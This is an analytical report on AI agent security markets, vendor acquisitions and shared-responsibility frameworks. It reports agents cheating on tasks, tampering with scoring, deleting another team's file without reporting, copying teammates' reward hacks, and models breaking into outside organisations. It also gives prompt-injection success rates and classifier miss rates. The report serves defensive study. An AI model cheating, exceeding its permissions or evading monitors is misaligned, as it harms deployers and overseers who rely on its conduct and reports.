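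Press estimates were higher than the buyers' figures for two of the deals. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) cited a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that valued the startup at $250 million to $300 million. The price in CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* is also an estimate. The buyers' figures are the better guide, though Check Point's covers only net cash and may leave out other parts of the deal.

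None of the six buyers is an AI lab, so these sales leave the argument about incentives mostly intact. Lakera can still criticise an OpenAI or Anthropic model without embarrassing its owner, Check Point, whose customers may use models from both. But customers do lose suppliers whose whole business is the guardrail. Snyk presented Invariant as an addition to a platform that also covers ordinary software flaws, and F5 planned to build CalypsoAI's features into its own platform. Customers who want only the guardrail may find it harder to buy separately, or to leave the platform later.

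The Invariant deal also shows what a small outside team can contribute. SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) reports that the company had spun off from the university ETH Zurich only the year before. By the time of the deal, according to Snyk, its researchers had discovered and named "tool poisoning", an attack that hides instructions in a tool's description.

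Anaconda is a more awkward owner than the security companies. On 15 July 2026, three weeks before the Enkrypt announcement, Anaconda (2026) reported buying Kilo Code, whose coding agent works with models from many labs and has more than 3 million users. Anaconda describes Enkrypt as vendor-neutral, and Anaconda has no model of its own to defend. But when Enkrypt checks a Kilo agent, Anaconda sells both the guardrail and the harness, so it has the same reason as a lab to avoid blocking too many tasks.

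### OpenAI buys a tool that tests its rivals

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is a harder case because the buyer is a lab. Promptfoo is a testing tool, not a runtime guardrail. Developers use it before release to try hostile prompts on an AI system and score the replies. They can run the same tests on models from several labs. A retailer might use the results to choose between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's, or to decide which actions its guardrail should block.

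OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March 2026 that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo and planned to build the startup's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running workplace agents. The companies didn't disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Promptfoo had a staff of 23, but its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used its tool, with 130,000 active each month, as had teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. They promised that the tool would remain open source and keep supporting a range of providers and models.

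The deal still had to meet closing conditions in March, but it appears to have closed within weeks. By mid-April, Promptfoo's developers described it on their project page as "now part of OpenAI". Promptfoo kept its MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code, and it could still compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's and others. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its own testing product, and recommended Promptfoo to Evals users, so it probably doesn't intend to abandon the open-source project.

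The AI company TinyFish is less reassured. In a short commentary, it argues that developers relied on Promptfoo because it "belonged to nobody", and that OpenAI has announced no barrier between the open-source project and its own commercial platform. TinyFish also reports that the default grader for Promptfoo's attack tests runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, though it doesn't allege that OpenAI has skewed any result.

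OpenAI's ownership could affect the results even if nobody falsifies a score. Its staff can decide which new attacks to add first, and they might take longer to add one that exposes a weakness in OpenAI's models than one that exposes a weakness in a rival's. The choice of grading model could also affect scores, if models tend to rate replies that resemble their own more highly.

Promptfoo's open licence gives users some protection. They can read the code, run the tests on their own computers and change how it grades replies. If OpenAI dropped support for Anthropic's models, other developers could copy the project and restore that support, although TinyFish doubts that they could as easily recreate its community of 248 contributors. Customers of a classifier that runs only on the vendor's servers would have less protection. If a lab bought the classifier and made it stricter with other labs'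 agents, customers would find the change much harder to notice.

The labs are also moving into other areas of security. OpenAI made Codex Security more widely available on the day it announced the Promptfoo deal, and Anthropic had launched Claude Code Security the month before, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Both products look for weaknesses in software and don't check an agent's actions, but they compete with Snyk, which now owns a guardrail vendor.

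### The startups that remain

Investors are still funding new independent vendors. HiddenLayer raised $100 million on 2 September 2026 in a round led by the investment firm Delta-v Capital, according to SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*. The round brought its total funding to more than $155 million. HiddenLayer reports that its annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in a year and that it signed over 50 new platform customers. It didn't publish the revenue figure, so the growth may have started from a small base. The company will spend some of the new money on protecting coding agents while they run.

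HiddenLayer belongs to neither a lab nor a large security company, but it has ties to the companies whose products it checks. Its investors include M12, the venture fund of Microsoft, which sells a platform for building agents. HiddenLayer also helps a leading lab, which it doesn't name, secure a service with more than 700 million weekly users. The contract suggests that at least one lab sees value in outside help, but it also gives HiddenLayer a large customer that it might not want to criticise in public. Buyers can't judge how much this matters without knowing what share of HiddenLayer's revenue comes from that lab.

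Runta is much younger. *a16z leads a $20M seed in AI agent startup Runta* (Dina, 2026) reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led Runta's first funding round, of $20 million, in July 2026. The Information put the company's value at more than $100 million. Runta runs agents in isolated environments and limits which files they can reach and how much they can spend, which its founder, Guanlan Dai, compares to childproofing a house.

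Andreessen Horowitz also backed Promptfoo, an AI security company that a lab has since bought. Venture investors eventually need to sell their shares, and recent prices give them a reason to accept an offer. For example, F5 paid $180 million for CalypsoAI, which had raised a little over $40 million. A buyer who chooses Runta or HiddenLayer for its independence should therefore ask what the contract provides if the vendor is sold.

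### Gartner's view of the market

Many large companies consult Gartner's reports before they buy software, so the terms it uses affect what they look for. In February 2026 Gartner published its first guide to "guardian agents", its name for software that supervises AI agents and helps keep their actions within set goals and boundaries. The term covers more than runtime guardrails, because Gartner also expects a guardian agent to keep track of a company's AI agents and continually assess whether they are secure and follow the rules.

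Litan and Plummer (2026) firmly favor independent suppliers in *Market Guide for Guardian Agents*. They call for a "neutral, trusted guardian agent layer" that works across all providers. Their main reason, according to an unofficial summary, *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, is that a cloud company's safeguards don't extend beyond its own cloud. AgilePoint, a vendor that gives away copies of the guide, says they also found that none of the largest cloud companies offered a complete product. Cato Networks, another vendor, says one of the guide's main points is to prioritize products independent of the agent platforms.

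Gartner uses "independent" to mean independent of the platforms that build and host agents. The term doesn't exclude large security companies, and the guide's sample of vendors includes SentinelOne with Prompt Security. The sample also includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, which supply guardrails with their own agent platforms. Being listed is therefore no evidence of independence, and Gartner doesn't rate the vendors in guides of this kind. NeuralTrust (2026), which sells runtime protection, nevertheless announced its inclusion as a sign of "the growing need for independent oversight".

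The market is still small. In its guide, Gartner describes current deployments as mainly prototypes or pilots. Companies spend less than 1% of their agent budgets on guardian agents, and Gartner forecasts that this share will rise to 5% to 7% by 2028, according to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026).

The guide forecasts that guardian agents will make up at least 6% of the agent market in 2030, worth more than $3 billion a year. Eight months earlier, Gartner (2025) had forecast 10–15% by the same year. The forecasts are compatible because the new figure is a minimum, but Gartner seems to have become more cautious. The dollar amount depends on a forecast by another research firm, MarketsandMarkets, that companies will spend $52.6 billion on agents in 2030, 6% of which is about $3.2 billion.

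Gartner forecasts that by 2029, at more than 70% of organisations, independent guardian agents will remove the need for almost half of the older security systems that protect AI agents' activities. Avivah Litan, one of the guide's lead authors, told IT Brew that the established security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point were all buying AI security vendors. If they own the replacements, many customers will get the new product from their existing supplier.

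### One more supplier, and the lab's permission

An outside guardrail adds one more supplier to trust. It may read customers' letters and payment details, and some products hold credentials for the systems the agent uses. A break-in at the vendor could expose many clients at once. If the guardrail itself uses a language model, an attacker can aim a prompt injection at the guardrail as well as the agent.

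Gartner's analysts accept this objection. IT Brew reports that they warn that supervising agents without independent safeguards could introduce new errors and vulnerabilities. The unofficial summary lists five controls for the guardians themselves: as few permissions as possible, filters on what they read and write, restricted and reversible actions, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and a log that nobody can alter. Gartner also advises trying fixed rules first, then statistical monitoring, and using a language model as judge mainly for cases that the cheaper methods can't settle.

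How well this answers the objection depends on the product. A retailer that runs an open-source policy engine on its own servers gives no customer data to anyone new. Enkrypt AI offers to run its guardrails inside a customer's own environment, which keeps the data there too. The objection applies much more strongly to a hosted classifier that reads every message. It also applies again whenever a vendor is sold. A retailer that vetted Lakera in the summer of 2025 was dealing with its new owner, Check Point, by the end of the year.

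A retailer can limit its dependence on any vendor by writing its rules in an open language such as Rego. It could then move the $500 refund rule to another engine without starting again, though it would have to connect the new engine to its harness and records. Months of adjustments to one vendor's classifier would be harder to transfer.

The other main objection is that outside suppliers need the labs' cooperation. Enkrypt is an official partner for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's service for large companies, and can apply its audit and guardrail controls there. When Anaconda bought Enkrypt in August 2026, the equivalent for Anthropic's customers was still "coming soon". A lab that hosts an agent can decide which outside companies to connect, what to show them, and whether they can stop an action or only read about it afterwards, and it can change these terms later. According to the unofficial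 summary, Gartner sees the same problem between cloud companies, since interactions that cross from one cloud to another go unsupervised unless the providers cooperate.

Vendors can reply that a deployer often doesn't need the lab's permission. The retailer holds the Stripe key and can send every refund request through its own gateway, whichever model wrote the request. The gateway works only if the agent has no other route to Stripe, and Orchid warns that gateways can give "false comfort" when teams bypass them. But the retailer and Stripe can close those other routes without the lab.

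This reply is much weaker when the whole agent runs on a lab's servers and uses the lab's own connections to email, files and payments. The deployer can then install only the checks the lab allows. The deployer can still withhold a permission or refuse to connect the payment system, but that also stops the agent from issuing legitimate refunds.

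## The case for building safety into the model and its platform

A lab may be able to shut out other companies' guardrails, but it can also provide protection that those companies can't. Only the lab can retrain a model that proposes bad refunds. It often designs the harness and the sandbox too, so it can remove an ability from the agent instead of checking each use. Its fixes can reach every customer, including small retailers that would never have bought a guardrail. The lab also learns from failures across all its customers, whereas one retailer may see a particular failure only once.

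In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gave figures on how well this works in the company's chat service, its coding agent Claude Code, and Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. Some figures measure harm and others only inconvenience.

### Approval requests and the sandbox

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting a job, but only 3% of requests for single actions.

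An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence of inattention. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, without telling them what the study was measuring. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. None of their own code was at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Even so, the result counts against any guardrail, from a lab or anyone else, that handles hard cases by asking a busy person.

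Before this experiment, Anthropic had added a sandbox to Claude Code because users were approving requests carelessly. Inside it, the agent can read files and edit the current project, but can't use the network by default. Claude rarely needs to ask permission within those limits, and permission requests fell by 84%. That figure measures the drop in interruptions, not in harm, and it depends more on the sandbox's settings than on which model runs inside. The sandbox improves safety because its limits apply whatever the model proposes, and because users have more attention left for the remaining requests.

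### An automatic check in place of a person

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a classifier replaces most approval requests in that mode. Reading files and editing the current project need no check. For most other actions, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision with a bias towards blocking. If the result is to block, the classifier evaluates the action again with step-by-step reasoning.

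The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision. It also removes the tools' results, because they may contain hostile text. This would be a drawback for the retailer, because the evidence against the $4,000 refund is an empty line in a tool's result, and a check built this way would never receive it.

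In May, Anthropic reported that auto mode's classifier caught about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. The classifier missed about nine of 52 such actions from real sessions (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

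Later tests used different cases and produced very different miss rates. Auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study. Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, attacked it with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. The 17% and 81% rates are compatible because the classifier does worst when permission is unclear. None of these tests repeats the original one, so they don't show how much newer models have helped.

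Auto mode shows how quickly a lab can get an improvement to its customers. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Customers got the stronger classifier even if they had never heard of Apollo.

Anthropic could also compare results across many customers. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and because users had chosen their own mode, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

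### Attacks on the model

Anthropic cites prompt injection results from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark by Gray Swan, which tests the safety of AI models. A single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, while attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded about 5–6% of the time. Repetition alone could explain the increase, since 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would succeed at least once about 10% of the time. The higher figure matters more for a refund agent, because a stranger can write to the retailer 100 times.

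For its newer models, Anthropic commissioned a different test, in which an outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With the permission checks off, attempts succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance came from the models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with the automatic review in OpenAI's Codex, so the harness made a large difference for that model.

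The attackers had prepared these attacks against Opus 4.7 and didn't adapt them to each new model, so the result doesn't show that the 5–6% has fallen to zero. OpenAI had also released a newer version of its review by the time Anthropic published. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, still finds successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

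Low rates on these tests don't protect a company whose own employee gives the model a stranger's instructions. In an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a harmful request that looked like routine work. Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access would have stopped it. It advises designing those limits first and then steering the model's behaviour. The exercise therefore supports building safety into the platform more than it supports relying on the model's training.

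### How much models differ

Models from different labs behave differently, as we would expect if training matters. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

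Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent assigned to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Models from the same lab also differ. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but they can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. A company that switches from a model at the bottom of this ranking to one at the top can expect much less cheating before it installs any guardrail.

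However, the ranking changes with the test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection. A model's settings also affect how well it resists attacks. Cisco, which sells AI security products, found that turning on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks spread over several messages by about 45 percentage points. A retailer that uses a model inside someone else's product may not know which settings the model is using.

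The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested AI models for cheating in cybersecurity exercises, and every model attempted it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, in The Next Web, gives rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, across 475 runs each. The institute treats its rates as minimums because its automatic monitor may miss some cases. According to The Decoder, it also concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a lab trains a model, not only on how capable the model is. That supports correcting the problem at the lab, since an outside guardrail can block an attempt to cheat but can't make the agent less likely to try again.

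A model that behaves well alone may not do so when working with other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the shared record marked that cheat as accepted, 94% of them cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. If the retailer's agents share notes on past cases, one improper refund could lead to others.

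### A sandbox that shut out security software

Many people who use Claude Cowork can't judge whether a computer command is safe, so Anthropic relies on isolating the agent. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Until the user connected other services, the agent could reach only the folders the user had chosen, and passwords stayed outside the virtual machine.

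Customers' security teams then asked why their own software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. The agent ran in a virtual machine to protect the rest of the computer, and the endpoint software could detect the virtual machine only as a single program, without any of the activity inside it. In May, Anthropic was offering administrators logs they could retrieve afterwards, and it conceded that this was not the same as live monitoring.

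A guardrail vendor can't fix this from outside. Products like CrowdStrike's, which depend on a sensor on the employee's computer, can check only what that sensor can observe. Cowork can also run on Anthropic's servers, where the customer has no sensor.

By July, Anthropic offered a live record of Cowork's tool calls. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes this and several other controls. The table also includes the hooks in Claude Code, which some guardrail vendors already use.

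| Interface | What the customer or its vendor can do | Can it stop an action? |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks in Claude Code | Run their own code before and after a tool call | Yes |
| Cowork's event stream | See each tool call, its inputs, the user and the outcome | No |
| Connector controls | Remove single abilities, such as sending or deleting | Yes, for every use of that ability |
| Network allowlist | Limit the addresses that the agent can reach | Yes, by address |
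| Off switch | Disable connectors for every user, including in active sessions | Yes, but for everyone |
| Compliance API and audit logs | Nothing for Cowork as of July 2026 | No |

The event stream includes whether each call succeeded and how long it took, so the full record can arrive only after the call has finished. A vendor that reads the stream could notice the $4,000 refund quickly, but the money would already be gone. Anthropic's connector controls could prevent the refund only by removing the agent's ability to issue refunds. To apply its own rule about returns, the retailer would still need a gateway between the agent and the payment system.

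Other labs and cloud companies also decide what outsiders can do on their platforms, as OpenAI did when it admitted Enkrypt AI to ChatGPT Enterprise. A lab's own controls on the same model can vary with where a customer buys it. When auto mode became the default for individual subscribers in August, it remained optional for customers who got Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

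Labs have a security reason to limit outside access. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported flaws that let Claude Code run a hook from a downloaded project before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer first. The interface that lets a guardrail vendor check an agent can also give an attacker a way in. But a lab could cite the same reason to keep out a competitor, and customers would find it hard to tell whether security was the real motive.

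Some checks work only from inside the platform. After one containment failure, Anthropic added a check within Cowork's virtual machine, because only software there could identify a request as coming from the customer's own session. Anthropic's servers could not distinguish the request from any other customer's. However, the component that failed was one Anthropic had built itself, while the standard isolation software worked. Anthropic now advises caution with custom components, and its experience supports building the platform with widely tested software from other developers.

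### Labs that mark their own work

Most of the results for Claude's protections come from Anthropic, which sells those protections. Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that companies test their agents by their own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results.

Defenders of built-in safety can answer that outsiders can test the protections a company builds. Apollo kept some of its attacks secret from Anthropic and used them to check whether the improvements worked on new cases. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that labs can't train on them. It funds its public tests itself, though Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government, so it doesn't depend on sales to the labs. Deployers can also run their own tests, though OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, a popular tool for this.

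Labs have sometimes supported tests that made them look bad. Gray Swan (2025) ran a public contest with the institute in which people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, and about 62,000 succeeded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported the contest, according to The Decoder, and every system broke its security rules under attack. Anthropic also chose to publish auto mode's 17% miss rate. However, it also chose Trajectory Labs, and it published a comparison in which its own models beat OpenAI's.

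Disclosure after an accident is also uneven. Semafor reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that their models broke into outside organisations. In one case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked, five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement.

An independent test can also go out of date as soon as the lab changes the model. In November 2025 Anthropic moved an internal agent, which read logs and organised the response to system failures, from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. Clinton reports that the agent then found the cause of a failure and, on its own initiative, asked another agent to write a repair. A person reviewed the repair before it went live because the permissions still required a review. Clinton advises limiting what an agent can access and do, rather than relying on what the current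 model seems unable to do.

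## The case for dividing responsibility by layer, with the deployer answerable

Clinton advises limiting what an agent can access and do. A lab can build those limits into its product, but it can't decide how a particular retailer should set them. Supporters of a third view therefore want each company to answer for the part of the agent it controls, and the deployer to answer for the result. They borrow the idea from cloud computing, where customers and suppliers have divided security duties for more than a decade.

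### The cloud precedent

When companies first moved their data to rented servers, they often believed that Amazon Web Services, or whichever company ran their software, was responsible for safeguarding it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026). Amazon taught them that it secured the cloud itself and that they had to secure whatever they put there. Under this division, a retailer is at fault if it leaves its customer database open to the public on a well-run server.

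Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion article, divides responsibility according to what the customer rents. A customer that rents only infrastructure has the most control and the most responsibility. The provider takes on more when it also runs a platform for building software, and still more when it supplies a finished application. Even then, the customer controls who can log in and what data they enter.

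Researchers at the company that employs the article's author found flaws in several AI tools, including some that let outsiders steal data or corrupt an AI system's memory. When the researchers reported the flaws, vendors almost always replied that they were responsible only for the model. A security company has an interest in publicising such replies, but they show how a flaw can end up with no one taking responsibility for it.

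Dividing duties this way makes sense for agents because each party can fix things that the others can't. Only the lab can retrain its model, and only the platform's operator can repair the barriers between its customers. The deployer knows best what the agent is for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew the subscription so that it can keep working. The company may allow payments of that size to that vendor, so every technical check could pass, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract.

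OpenAI's guide states that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome". That position suits a company that sells models, but the invoice example would apply equally to another lab's agent.

### Five layers and one owner for each part

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) turns the idea into a detailed scheme. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry project under the standards body OASIS, and its governing board approved the framework on 26 May 2026. The framework has five layers:

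- **Business and usage:** what an organisation uses AI for, its policies and its compliance with the law.
- **Information:** the data an AI system can reach and the rules for handling it.
- **Application:** the product around the model, including its tools and safety systems.
- **Platform:** the services that run the model.
- **Model provider:** the training, testing and documentation of the model.

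CoSAI's main rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, which has to answer for it. Other parties can provide support or be "responsible", which in charts of this kind usually means doing the work. For an application's safety systems, CoSAI makes the developer accountable and the organisation using the application responsible, with support from the lab and the platform companies.

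The framework applies this to a prompt injection that gets past a customer-service chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data. The lab is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for the isolation that should limit the damage, the application developer for the guardrails and data access controls, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. The one-owner rule still works even if all four failed, because each is accountable for a different failure.

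CoSAI (2026) names contributors from companies including Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, and its reviewers included staff from Google, Amazon and Dell. Companies that train models therefore helped decide which duties belong to labs, and Cisco, which sells AI security products, helped decide where guardrails fit. The acknowledgements name no bank or hospital, though several contributors list no employer. The framework still makes labs answerable for their models' weakness to prompt injection.

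It also moves duties towards suppliers as agents become more independent. CoSAI uses six levels of autonomy, from L0 to L5:

| Level | What people do | Who answers for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | Do the work themselves or start each action | The user or the organisation |
| L2–L3 | Approve a plan, or supervise the agent as it works within guardrails | The application developer |
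| L4–L5 | Handle exceptions, or review the work afterwards | The application developer and the agent platform's provider |

At the top two levels of autonomy, the deploying organisation still answers for the agent's boundaries and for how people can intervene. CoSAI also demands more evidence as autonomy rises. It says organisations should test human override every quarter at L2 and L3, and the kill switch monthly or after each deployment at L4 and L5.

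The refund agent doesn't fit neatly into one level. Under the $500 rule, it pays a $40 refund without asking anyone and sends larger requests to a person, which resembles L4. The $4,000 request waits for approval, which resembles L2. If the retailer classified each refund separately, the platform's provider would share accountability for the $40 refund but not for the $4,000 one. But CoSAI tells organisations to classify each agent, so the retailer would have to choose one level for both.

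Shared accountability at L4 and L5 is also hard to reconcile with the rule of one accountable party. Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, handles a similar problem by splitting the activity into smaller ones. (Chuvala is a consultant who sells help with such mappings, and CoSAI hasn't endorsed this one.) For example, keeping an application running and keeping the model available are separate activities, so each can have its own owner. Similarly, the platform's provider could own delivering refund requests to the approval queue, while the retailer owned choosing which requests go there. A bad decision by the model would be much harder to divide, because the model's training and the retailer's instructions both contribute to it.

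### An owner who can't pass on the duty

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, began with a list of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 subject areas, up from 243 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). One objective is to have the system independently audited at least once a year.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) divides the work among five roles in the supply chain: the cloud service provider, the model provider, the orchestrated service provider, the application provider and the AI customer. An orchestrated service provider supplies the platform that connects models to a company's systems and governs their use there.

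These roles suit ordinary AI services better than agents that act independently and delegate work, so in June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published an extension, the *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026). It maps the matrix's division of controls onto the ten layers of an agent described in the alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), which run from infrastructure at the bottom to governance and accountability at the top. The extension also introduces an "Agent Owner", who has "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything the agent does.

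CoSAI's framework has no equivalent. It gives each component an owner, so an accident with three causes may have three accountable parties and nobody who answers for the whole accident. That helps engineers decide who should fix what, but it's little use to a customer who wants one company to put things right. For the refund agent, the retailer is the obvious Agent Owner. Even if it paid other companies to run the agent and check its actions, it would still have to answer for the refund.

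A single owner is especially useful when agents delegate to other agents. Srinivasan (2026), writing for a Berkeley law journal's blog, points out that existing legal frameworks are based on the assumption that a person authorised a specific AI system and that its developer can be identified. Suppose the retailer's agent chooses another company's agent to check the courier's records. Nobody at the retailer chose that second agent, and perhaps nobody there knows who made it. The alliance's model defines chains of accountability for such delegation and makes the Agent Owner answerable for all of the agent's actions. CoSAI's first version is vaguer and describes the customer's duty for coordinating several agents only as "Shared".

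### Shorter lists from the labs and Google

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, also calls agent security a shared responsibility. Its 3 June 2026 brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, gives the most concrete advice to deployers. They can run agents in sandboxes, grant as few permissions as possible, watch for unusual behaviour, check inputs and outputs, and keep logs. Model developers can assess general risks, help others build safeguards, and keep working on defences against attacks such as prompt injection.

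The brief also names "tooling and harness providers" but gives them no duties, which is surprising because it describes the harness as a natural place to monitor agents and enforce rules. It doesn't make any single party accountable for the result either. Its most useful principle is that security guidance for each party should match the layers that party directly controls.

Google Cloud's security page for the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform follows the older cloud pattern. Google secures the data centres, the network and the platform. The customer manages access, secures its own applications, monitors them for incidents and complies with the laws that apply to its business. This division doesn't specifically address an agent that has the right permissions but takes the wrong action. The customer's duty to secure its applications comes closest, so the retailer would probably be responsible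 for a bad refund. Under CoSAI's framework, the lab would at least have to answer for any weakness in the model that contributed to the error.

### Who owns each failure of the refund agent

Suppose the retailer builds its own agent with a lab's model and another company's agent platform, then buys a separate guardrail. The table applies general definitions from CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance to a refund agent, an example neither group uses. Under the alliance's model, the retailer, as Agent Owner, would also be ultimately accountable for every row.

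| Failure | CoSAI's accountable party | Closest Cloud Security Alliance role |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys hidden instructions in a customer's letter | The lab, for the model's weakness | Model provider: the lab |
| The platform releases a refund that it should have held for approval | The agent platform's provider | Orchestrated service provider: the platform company |
| No rule checks the warehouse's returns record | The retailer, as application developer | Application provider: the retailer |
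| The retailer allows refunds of any size | The retailer, as deploying organisation | AI customer: the retailer |
| The guardrail fails to flag an attack | The retailer, as application developer | No exact match for the guardrail vendor |

The retailer appears so often partly because it built the agent. If it bought a finished customer-service agent, the seller would be the application developer in CoSAI's terms and would answer for the safety systems, while the retailer would still set the business rules. The missing check on the returns record would be hard to assign because it is both a business rule and a safety measure. The retailer and the seller would need to agree before launch who would write it.

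As the provider of the refund tool, Stripe does not obviously fit any of CoSAI's eight types of actor or the alliance's five roles. The Frontier Model Forum does cover companies whose services agents use, and suggests that these companies may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do.

Neither CoSAI's list nor the alliance's has a role for a separate guardrail vendor. CoSAI's closest category is the provider of an agent platform or framework, which has "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool calls. An MCP proxy does much of that job, but the category is for companies that supply the environment in which developers build and run agents, and CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for an application's safety systems. Chuvala similarly concludes that a company that routes its model traffic through Cloudflare's gateway has added a component that the company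 itself owns.

Of the Cloud Security Alliance's roles, the orchestrated service provider is the closest to a guardrail vendor. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) describes a supplier of platforms that "integrate and govern models". A vendor whose gateway controls all of a company's agents might qualify, but one that only scores text for signs of attack probably wouldn't. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* also advises customers to evaluate the companies that their AI suppliers rely on, so a retailer that buys a finished agent should ask whose guardrail it contains.

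A buyer that uses a guardrail to carry out its duty therefore still holds that duty. A guardrail vendor can be independent of the lab, as its salespeople promise, and still not be accountable itself under either scheme when its product misses an attack.

### Answering for a model the deployer can't inspect

The main objection to this view is that the deployer may have to answer for conduct it can't inspect or change. The software reseller SoftwareOne (2026) argues that the cloud model worked because its layers were separable, and each had a clear owner whose duties ended at clear points. Anyone with access can check whether a retailer left its database open, but a bad refund could result from the model's training, the harness, the retailer's instructions and the customer's letter all at once.

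OpenAI concedes that some of the infrastructure behind an agent may be opaque to the company using it. The model can also change after the deployer tests it. Chuvala warns that its behaviour can differ even between minor releases, so a retailer that tested its agent in May might be responsible for different behaviour in June.

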